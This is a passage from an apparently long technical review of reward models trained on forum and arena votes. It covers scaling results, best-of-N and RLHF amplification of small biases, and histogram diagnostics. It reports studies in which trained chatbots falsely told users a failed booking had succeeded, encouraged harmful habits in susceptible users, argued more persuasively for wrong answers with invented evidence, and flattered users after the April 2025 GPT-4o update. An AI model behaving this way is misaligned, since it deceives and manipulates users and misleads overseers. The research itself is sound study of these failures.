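Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose team, like WorldPM's, includes researchers from Fudan University, tested a version of WorldPM in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They used several reward models to train four chatbots. Of the five conventional reward models, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, further trained on UltraFeedback, produced the best average result for every chatbot. This supports its general usefulness, but the next largest conventional model had only 27 billion parameters, so the advantage may come from size rather than from votes. The team's own 7-billion-parameter model, which had never trained on forum votes, did better still, but it could compare each answer with a reference answer during chatbot training, which the others could not do.

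Evidence from other preference data suggests that more data alone is not enough. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their reward model over its starting version, while training on pairs that people and language models had checked kept improving it. The uncurated pairs came from many public datasets, often with labels from language models, so the result does not directly contradict WorldPM's gains from Stack Exchange data.

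The same paper also tests arena votes more directly. A reward model trained on about 100,000 of them predicted other arena votes with 69.4% accuracy, the highest for any public dataset tested, but scored only 58.4% on the full RM-Bench. A model trained on an earlier set of 55,000 arena votes scored 67.1% and 55.6% on the same two tests. But on questions with checkable answers, the model trained on the larger set did worse, at 60.3% against 64.0%. The two sets differ in more than size, but the comparison gives no evidence that extra arena votes teach a model to recognise correct answers.

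Making a reward model larger does not necessarily reduce its bias toward attractive formatting either. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a 9-billion-parameter reward model that scored 42.4% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. A related model three times as large scored 42.1%. By contrast, when models from one family were trained on the curated data of Liu and colleagues, accuracy on the hard part rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. Larger models seem to rely less on surface features only if their training data discourages it.

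*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on conversation instead of votes, using 186,000 cases in which a language model judged that a chatbot user's next message showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. More data improved the results, and of two datasets of equal size, the one with ten times as many users consistently gave better results. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, while two conventional 70-billion-parameter models scored 47.8% and 54.0%. A written complaint about a mistake may give more information about accuracy than a click on the preferred answer.

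But a few systematic errors still had a large effect. Users often complained when the chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. The number of examples stayed almost the same, but the smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that should be refused and fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, so neither version did well on both.

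### No test of evidence

WorldPM's test sets contain no answers paired with retrieved passages, and none measures how well answers use citations. The closest tests use planted errors and off-topic answers. A large language model can often detect a false statement using what it learned in earlier training, but it cannot determine whether a web page supports a claim unless the page is in its input. WorldPM's training input was limited to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, which leaves little room for sources alongside a question and a long answer.

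In the 2023 tests, an upvote-only model preferred answers written from irrelevant passages. Those tests would be a natural way to find out whether scale removes that fault, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Dou and colleagues ran them. WorldPM makes it likely that a larger model would make fewer gross errors of relevance, but gives little indication of how it would treat a fluent answer whose citations do not support it.

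Wang and colleagues note that developers increasingly check facts with retrieval and check mathematics and code with fixed rules, and they consider reward models indispensable mainly for subjective qualities. Training on 15 million votes brought no improvement on those qualities, and for them the paper recommends better ways of collecting and modelling preferences rather than more pre-training data.

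## What happens when a chatbot is trained on such scores?

Errors in a reward model's scores do no harm until a developer uses them. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour the highest-scoring answers, which are more likely to be overrated than the chatbot's answers in general. A bias that has little effect when comparing two answers can therefore shape most of what users read.

### How a small error grows

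Arena voters seemed to like citations whether or not the cited page supported the claim. Suppose a reward model has learned the same bias, and a chatbot puts an unsupported citation in 20% of its answers. The reward model scores everything else correctly, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it adds 0.1 for an unsupported citation, which actually makes the answer worse by 0.3.

The bonus makes little difference between two answers. An answer with an unsupported citation outscores one without it 59.5% of the time, instead of 50%. With best-of-N, the difference grows. Only an answer with the bonus can score above 1, and 2% of all answers do (a tenth of the 20%). If the N answers include any of these, one of them wins. If not, an answer with an unsupported citation still wins about 20% of the time. The overall chance that the winner has an unsupported citation is therefore

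$$P_N \approx 1 - 0.8 \times 0.98^N.$$

| N | Winner has an unsupported citation | Winner's average score | Winner's average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 42% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 78% | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 99.5% | 1.08 | 0.68 |

When N is 24 or more, the winning answer is more likely than not to have an unsupported citation. The average score keeps rising as N grows, but the real value peaks at around N = 15 and then falls. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that choosing from 256 answers works better than choosing from 16.

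The share of unsupported citations grows quickly here because quality has a ceiling. Many good answers are therefore nearly equal in quality, and the bonus determines which one scores highest. If quality followed a bell curve, the share would still approach 100%, but more slowly. If outstanding answers were more common than under a bell curve, the share could level off. If the chatbot never wrote unsupported citations, best-of-N would have none to select.

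*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a general formula. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N then changes the rate of the behaviour by

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big),$$

where the covariance is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have higher values of $U^{N-1}$. For large N, $U^{N-1}$ is close to zero for all but the very highest scores. A behaviour can therefore spread even if it lowers the average score, provided that a few examples of it score extremely high.

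Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If training reached the exact maximum of the objective $J(\pi)$ given earlier, the chatbot's probabilities would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes them add up to 1. A bonus of $b$ multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 0.04, the value that Singhal, Xu and colleagues used in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12. Unsupported citations would then rise from 20% of answers to 75%. Real training only approximates this maximum, so the actual change could be smaller.

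*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also tested the prediction on questions in which the user states a mistaken belief or challenges a correct answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N became more likely to choose an agreeing answer on those questions and a correction on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens good preferences as well as bad ones, and the average effect depends on the mix of questions.

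The researchers also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is greatest when the person who asks the question also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Arena users and people who click a thumbs-up judge answers to their own questions, whereas most voters on Stack Exchange did not ask the question. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

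### Longer answers from upvote scores

Rosset and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their upvote-only scores, but Singhal and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year. They trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens. It might have grown further, but the answers were already close to the length limit.

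The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to 250 tokens. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original chatbot's 59% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained on the upvote scores. By this measure, the learned scores were no more useful than a length target, although the judges may also favour long answers. The reward model had learned more than length, since about half of the increase in score remained when the team compared answers of similar length.

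The chatbot's answers grew longer at least partly because the longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of the training pairs. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the chatbot's average answer shrank to 148 tokens. The judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time.

A newer reward model may instead push a chatbot toward shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent. Several of the recent ones penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the older preference for length. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer expressed with doubt. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots on these scores, but doing so would probably make a chatbot's answers more confident,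 including the wrong ones.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

Researchers need questions with known answers to check whether a chatbot improves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A chatbot built on Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, and one version used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

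The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers from before and after training. The judges could read the passage, had three minutes per question and earned extra pay for correct decisions. A second version of the experiment used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. A third version used programming problems and rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests. For that version, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

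| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of answers judged correct | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three versions of the chatbot. Its wrong answers became harder to spot because its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more plausible. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the chatbot became more accurate and misled people far less often.

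In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code. During training, the chatbot saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage. According to GPT-4o, this was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, and none of the passage. A chatbot trained this way can raise its score by arguing better but has little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

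The critics repeated the arena-vote version with a newer chatbot and different prompts, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the chatbot failed to learn, but the drop in the original setup may also depend on the older model or its prompts. They did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three versions.

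Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who lack the time to read a long source. They added that cutting long inputs short is common in training software, and that they never told the chatbot to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction and presents the setup as standard practice.

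The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes chatbots misleading, but it doesn't refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from this chatbot. One disputed condition is realistic for community votes, since the upvote-only model and WorldPM also learned without sources in their input. Hiding most of the passage from the chatbot that has to answer is much less realistic.

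### Training directly on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from language models playing the users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from answers marked good or bad and needs neither paired answers nor a separate reward model.

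In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described harmful habits, and some approved when the chatbot encouraged those habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

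Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the results on standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking.

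These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn during training to find and exploit a weakness in a small group's feedback, but not how common such weaknesses are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

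In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

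OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. Others make stronger causal claims. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the cause as overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and Chandna and colleagues attribute misleading behaviour in deployed systems to optimisation for user feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but neither of OpenAI's accounts compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

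OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says that such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. If training had made the model better at winning approval, that would tend to look like an improvement in a trial that measured approval, much as the average score kept rising in the best-of-N example.

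After restoring the old version, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even if user trials looked good. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback, but did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

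### Llama 4 Maverick on the arena

In the same month, Meta showed how far a developer can fit a chatbot to arena voters. Its launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, gave an arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta had released a different model to the public.

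Arena, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the contests in response. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also changed its rules.

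Meta described the model as a chat-optimised version, one of several it was testing, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article adds that the arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "experimental". The public version ranked 32nd when the arena added it, according to a post on X in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

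The gap in rank suggests that tailoring answers to voters' preferences can greatly improve a model's position, although the two versions may have differed in more than style. Meta has not said publicly whether it used a reward model trained on arena votes. The ranking also does not show that the experimental version was less accurate, since arena votes record only preference.

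## What can the distribution of scores reveal?

Finding a bias in a reward model takes fewer resources before a developer trains a chatbot on its scores than afterwards. One early check is to plot the scores of several groups of answers and see whether the groups rank in a sensible order. The plot can show that the model overrates or underrates a whole kind of answer, but it is easy to misread because scores for different questions have no common zero point.

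### Drawing the histograms

The check depends on knowing in advance how the groups should rank. For forum questions, Rosset and colleagues expected answers to related questions to score lowest, because they don't address the question asked, followed by human answers with few or negative votes. They expected most ChatGPT answers to score about as high as the most upvoted human ones. Their annotators compared answers to the same question, and their choices largely support this order.

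| Group expected to score as high or higher | Other group | Annotators preferred the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Related-question | 85.5% |
| Open-book | Related-question | 83.9% |
| Open-book | Least upvoted human | 88.8% |
| Closed-book | Least upvoted human | 82.1% |
| Open-book | Most upvoted human | 63.3% |

The evidence for two parts of the order is weaker. Annotators only slightly preferred open-book answers to closed-book ones, so a reward model that scores the two groups equally has not clearly failed. Annotators did not compare answers to related questions with the least upvoted answers, and a good answer to a similar question may sometimes help more than a bad answer to the question asked.

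With the groups chosen, the procedure has four steps.

1. Take questions that the reward model did not see in training, and collect answers from every group for each question.
2. Score all the answers with the same reward model and the same input format.
3. Draw one histogram per group on a shared axis, and mark the means.
4. Compare the groups by the difference in means, the overlap of the histograms, and the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of another.

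The last quantity is

$$W = P(s_a > s_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_a = s_b),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the scores of random answers from groups $a$ and $b$. Suppose both histograms are bell curves with the same standard deviation. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the curves share 62% of their area and the higher group wins 76% of the time. At two standard deviations, the overlap falls to 32% and the win rate rises to 92%.

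The mean alone can mislead when the distribution of scores is lopsided. If 90% of one group's answers score 0.8 and the rest score −4, the group's mean is 0.32. A second group whose answers all score 0.5 has a higher mean but loses 90% of its comparisons with the first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four arena prompts and found that real scores can depart from a bell curve.

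Raw gaps are also unsuitable for comparing two reward models, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every gap ten times as large without changing any ranking. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) therefore uses score gaps only within one reward model. To compare models, it counts how often each one scores one kind of answer above another, as $W$ does.

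The shape of a histogram can also reveal a poor scorer before any groups are compared, because a scorer that gives nearly every answer the same score can't separate good answers from bad ones. When Rosset and colleagues asked ChatGPT for scores directly, the results were heavily skewed. Asking it to list an answer's strengths and weaknesses first gave a more normal distribution on about 20,000 forum answers. About 680 of those answers had more downvotes than upvotes, so a useful scorer should have given some answers very low scores. A well-spread histogram does not prove that the scores are right.

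### The upvote-only model's histograms

Rosset and colleagues drew such histograms for their upvote-only model, using held-out Stack Exchange questions. The model scored ChatGPT answers written from relevant evidence below answers to related questions, although annotators preferred the ChatGPT answers.

The histogram, which put human and ChatGPT answers on the same axis, showed that the upvote-only model gave ChatGPT's writing low scores in general. One of the pair tests could not detect this because ChatGPT wrote both answers in each pair. In that test, the model usually scored open-book answers above closed-book ones, which looks like a healthy preference for evidence.

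The researchers drew the same plot for two reward models with additional training data. Adding related-question answers as losing answers corrected some of the problems. They judged that putting the groups in the right order required, at a minimum, also adding training pairs with open-book answers. They compared the plots by eye, so the comparison doesn't measure how much each addition helped.

### Similar rankings, different distributions

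In another pair of histograms, Rosset and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter reward models, both trained on upvotes and every kind of artificial pair. The models differed in the margin by which the better answer in a pair was required to outscore the other. For one model, the margin was 0.25 for every artificial pair. For the other, GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 100, and the difference between its scores determined the margin. The team dropped pairs whose GPT-4 scores differed by less than 5.

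The two models performed almost equally on most ranking tests. Both had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.749 on Stack Exchange, and they scored 0.696 and 0.697 on the history forum. Their histograms of scores for human and ChatGPT answers differed more. Rosset and colleagues concluded from these histograms that even a large reward model trained on both kinds of writing can overfit to the style or length of ChatGPT's answers, and that varying the margin may help prevent this.

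The forum rankings contained only human answers, so they were unlikely to reveal a bonus for ChatGPT's style. The constant-margin model scored ChatGPT's merged answers above the most upvoted human answers 99.0% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the variable-margin model. Annotators preferred the merged answer about 80% of the time, so the constant margin seems to have made the model score these answers too high, and the variable margin too low.

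The training pairs could explain this. To teach thoroughness, the researchers paired each merged answer with human answers that had fewer votes than its two sources. ChatGPT wrote every winner in these pairs and a person wrote every loser, so a model could reach the required margin of 0.25 by recognising ChatGPT's style. When the required margin varies between pairs, a fixed bonus for style no longer fits them all.

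However, the variable margin lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.375 to 0.315 on the task of ranking web passages by relevance.

### Why scores from different questions have no common zero

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same question. Suppose we add a number $c(x)$ to every score for question $x$, with a different number for each question:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

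The difference between two answers to the same question stays the same:

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + c(x) - r(x,y^-) - c(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Both losses depend only on this difference, so votes cannot determine $c(x)$, however many a developer collects. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for Bradley-Terry models. In a trained network, $c(x)$ depends on factors such as the starting model and the order of training, and may vary widely between questions.

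A histogram that combines scores from two questions can make off-topic answers appear to score higher than grounded ones if the tester has collected different numbers of answers for each question. This can happen even when the reward model scores grounded answers exactly 1 point above off-topic ones on both questions.

| | Grounded: score | Grounded: number | Off-topic: score | Off-topic: number |
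|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 90 |
| Question 2 | −2 | 90 | −3 | 10 |
| Pooled mean | −1.4 | 100 | 2.4 | 100 |

When scores are pooled across questions, off-topic answers average 3.8 points higher than grounded ones. A random grounded answer from the pool outscores a random off-topic one only 19% of the time, although grounded answers score higher in every comparison within a question. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the off-topic answers belong to the question with the higher scores.

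Having 50 answers in every cell corrects the gap between the pooled means, which are 1 and 0. But the pooled win rate is 75% instead of 100%, because an off-topic answer to question 1 still outscores a grounded answer to question 2. Differences between questions widen both histograms and make the groups look harder to separate than they are.

The remedy is to compare answers within each question and then average over the questions:

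$$\bar d = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{x}\Big(\bar r_{\text{grounded}}(x) - \bar r_{\text{off-topic}}(x)\Big).$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, and each $\bar r$ is a group's mean score on one question. In the example, $\bar d$ is 1 whatever the group sizes are. The tester can also calculate $W$ for each question and average it over the questions in the same way.

To keep the histograms, the tester can subtract the midpoint between the two group means from each question's scores before pooling them. In the example, this gives 0.5 for every grounded answer and −0.5 for every off-topic one. Subtracting the mean of all the answers to a question is less accurate when the groups differ in size. In the example, it restores the correct order but shrinks the gap from 1 point to 0.36. The margin of error should also come from resampling whole questions, since 90 answers to one question are not 90 independent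 pieces of evidence.

Even with this remedy, a reward model's preference for certain subjects can distort the test. For example, a model might score any text about cooking above any text about tax law. Votes would rarely correct this because the answers in a training pair are nearly always about the same subject. A cooking answer used as the off-topic answer to a tax question may then outscore a relevant one because of its subject. Answers to related questions reduce this risk because their subject is close to that of the original question.

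Scores do shift with the prompt in practice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model scored identical answers under two prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. Part of a score difference may be a constant preference $c$ for the first prompt, and part may be a bonus $b$ for answers scored under the prompt they were written for. On average, answers written for the first prompt then score $c+b$ higher under the first prompt than under the second, while answers written for the second score $c-b$ higher under the first. Half the difference between these two averages is $b$, which was about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

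In training, the constant has no effect when an algorithm compares answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N and group-based reinforcement learning do. The bonus still affects training in these cases, because it rewards a chatbot for tailoring its answer to the race or gender in the prompt. The constant can do harm if a developer keeps every answer that scores above a fixed number, since this favours questions with a high $c(x)$.

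The upvote-only histograms avoid the worst form of this problem because all the groups contain answers to the same held-out questions. But the number of related-question answers varied by question, averaging about 40, so some questions counted more than others in that group. This seems unlikely to reverse a large gap. A within-question win rate for open-book against related-question answers would show whether it does, but Rosset and colleagues don't report one.

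A developer who needs scores for different questions to share a zero point must add other information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows people to compare answers to different questions. Forum vote totals are a poor substitute for such comparisons, because a popular question brings more votes to all its answers.

### Average scores and arena ratings

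One way to avoid the offset problem is to have every chatbot answer the same questions, so that the same offsets enter every average. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, did this with answers from 24 chatbots to 805 questions. They scored the answers with five reward models and plotted each chatbot's average score against its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. An Elo rating summarises a chatbot's wins and losses in users' votes. If chatbots $O$ and $R$ have ratings $E_O$ and $E_R$, the expected share of wins for $O$ is

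$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}.$$

Higher-rated chatbots generally had higher average scores with all five reward models. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small chatbot further trained on preference data. It sometimes scored above chatbots with much higher ratings. When the researchers scored all 228 chatbots in the collection, many of the highest-scoring ones also had extra preference training and were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

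To measure the disagreement, Zhu and colleagues defined the Mismatch Degree:

$$\text{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat P(O) - P(O)}{\max\big(P(O),\,1-P(O)\big)}\right|,$$

where $\hat P(O)$ is the share of wins according to the reward scores. The small Gemma chatbot had a rating of 1216 and GPT-4o mini had 1273, so Gemma should have won about 42% of the time. With one widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the Mismatch Degree was 0.639, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79%. On factual questions it was 0.894, or about 94%, while on mathematics and reasoning it was only 0.322. These figures by subject assume that arena users would prefer Gemma equally often on every subject, which may not be true.

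Zhu and colleagues then looked for a single number $\Delta$ that, when added to all of Gemma's scores, would make its average predicted win rate match the arena ratings. They relabelled up to 20,000 pairs of answers with the adjusted scores and trained the reward model further on them. The Mismatch Degree fell to 0.03, and accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same pairs without the correction raised accuracy only to 68.9%.

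Training directly on about 55,000 arena votes worked much worse. The Mismatch Degree fell only to 0.459, and average accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 69.9% to 60.4%. The researchers say this is because arena datasets contain too few contests involving the overrated chatbot, whereas a rating combines evidence from contests against many opponents. This would explain the remaining mismatch but not the large fall in accuracy, which looks more like the weak results of other reward models trained on arena votes.

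The comparison also uses arena votes as the standard, so it can show where a reward model departs from the voters but not where the voters are wrong. A chatbot that wins votes with long, confident answers would have a high rating and a high average score, and its point on the plot would look normal.

The correction is crude as well, because it lowers all of one chatbot's scores, including those of good answers. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. Afterwards the ratio was 0.61, and the ratio for bold text had fallen from 1.24 to 0.87. The corrected labels therefore disfavoured bold text, although arena voters tend to favour it. That may be an improvement, but it doesn't bring the labels closer to the voters' preferences on bold text.

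### Every one-word answer to a single question

Offsets also disappear if there is only one question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which language models process text. The models' vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including code, emoji and text in many languages. Scoring all of them gave the complete distribution of one-token scores, with no need to choose which answers to test.

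Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. The score distributions were also lopsided, separating high-ranked tokens more finely than low-ranked ones. When the researchers phrased the question negatively, the models became more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. Common tokens also tended to score too high.

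The lowest-ranked words revealed biases that nobody had set out to test. In one model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "massacres" scored −9.31. The words "blacks" and "pathologist" both scored −9.25, close to words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues found that several reward models consistently gave lower scores to references to identity groups. They suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful text, in which such words often appear.

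One-word answers are very different from the long answers that forum voters judge, and many of the tokens are not answers at all. The researchers found similar biases when they used an optimisation method to search for longer sequences with extreme scores, but those sequences were not natural answers either. We cannot tell from a strange score for one word how the reward model treats a paragraph containing it.

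A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), applies the same exhaustive search to reward models from controlled training runs. It attributes some of the biases to the language model from which a reward model starts, so such biases need not come from votes or annotators.

### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, which hides disagreement among voters. If 60% of voters choose answer A over answer B, a Bradley-Terry model should score A 0.41 points higher than B. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the answers nearly equal or two groups of voters hold strong, opposite views.

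In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information "hidden context", which includes anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the voter is. They prove that, with unlimited data and random pairings, a Bradley-Terry model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives, a rule election theorists call the Borda count. The Borda count doesn't account for how much an answer matters to each person. If most users of a college-advice chatbot come from wealthy families, for example, the chatbot may learn to leave out a grant that poorer students need.

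The alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In a common version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, A wins only 64% of the time.

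Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparison data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model had no information about which instruction a rater had followed, but the spread of scores it predicted revealed the conflict between the two aims. Penalising answers with a wide spread also made the model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training.

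Ordinary reward models, which give each answer a single score, don't help find divisive answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. They plotted the models' predicted probability that the winning answer would be preferred, and the histograms looked similar whether or not the annotators had agreed. When they used small score gaps to predict disagreement, the single-score models had an AUC of only 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Their own models, which give each answer a mean and a spread, reached 0.62 and 0.58, and predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as the single-score models.

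Most of the disagreement had causes other than carelessness. Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the disputed pairs examined from one dataset and 44% from the other. Many people can therefore want short answers even when the average preference is for long ones.

More recent models allow the predicted distribution to have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws 32 scores for each answer from a small network that turns random noise into scores. On ratings of helpfulness, the distributions had separate peaks in 37.6% of cases when the human ratings were at most one point apart on a five-point scale, 55.5% when they were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when an answer had both low and high ratings. Separate peaks were more common when people disagreed more, as they should be, but they were also common when people nearly agreed.

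The spread is useful for deciding when not to trust a score. When the same researchers set aside the 30% of pairs whose two distributions were hardest to separate, accuracy on the remaining helpfulness pairs was 88.1%, compared with 80.8% on all of them.

The size of a predicted spread can be as arbitrary as the zero point. Doubling both means and both standard deviations in the formula above leaves every probability unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two extra labels per answer solve this problem: whether the answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Its mean and standard deviation must then both be 2. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models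 or from language-model judges, whose biases could carry over into the new reward model.

Predicted spreads also tend to fall too close to the middle of the range. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the predictions bunched there and did not distinguish well between moderate and strong disagreement.

Most of this evidence comes from having several annotators judge the same answers. Community votes are less suitable because an arena pair usually has only one voter, so disagreement can't be measured. Forum answers can have hundreds of votes, but the usual rules reduce them to one label per pair. A narrow spread also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since voters may agree on a wrong answer.

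### Gaps without causes

A histogram can show that one group scores below another, but not which feature causes the gap. Open-book answers differ from forum answers in their evidence, but also in length, tone, layout and number of citations. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.005 points per word, and the open-book answers are 100 words longer. They will score half a point lower even if evidence has no effect on the score.

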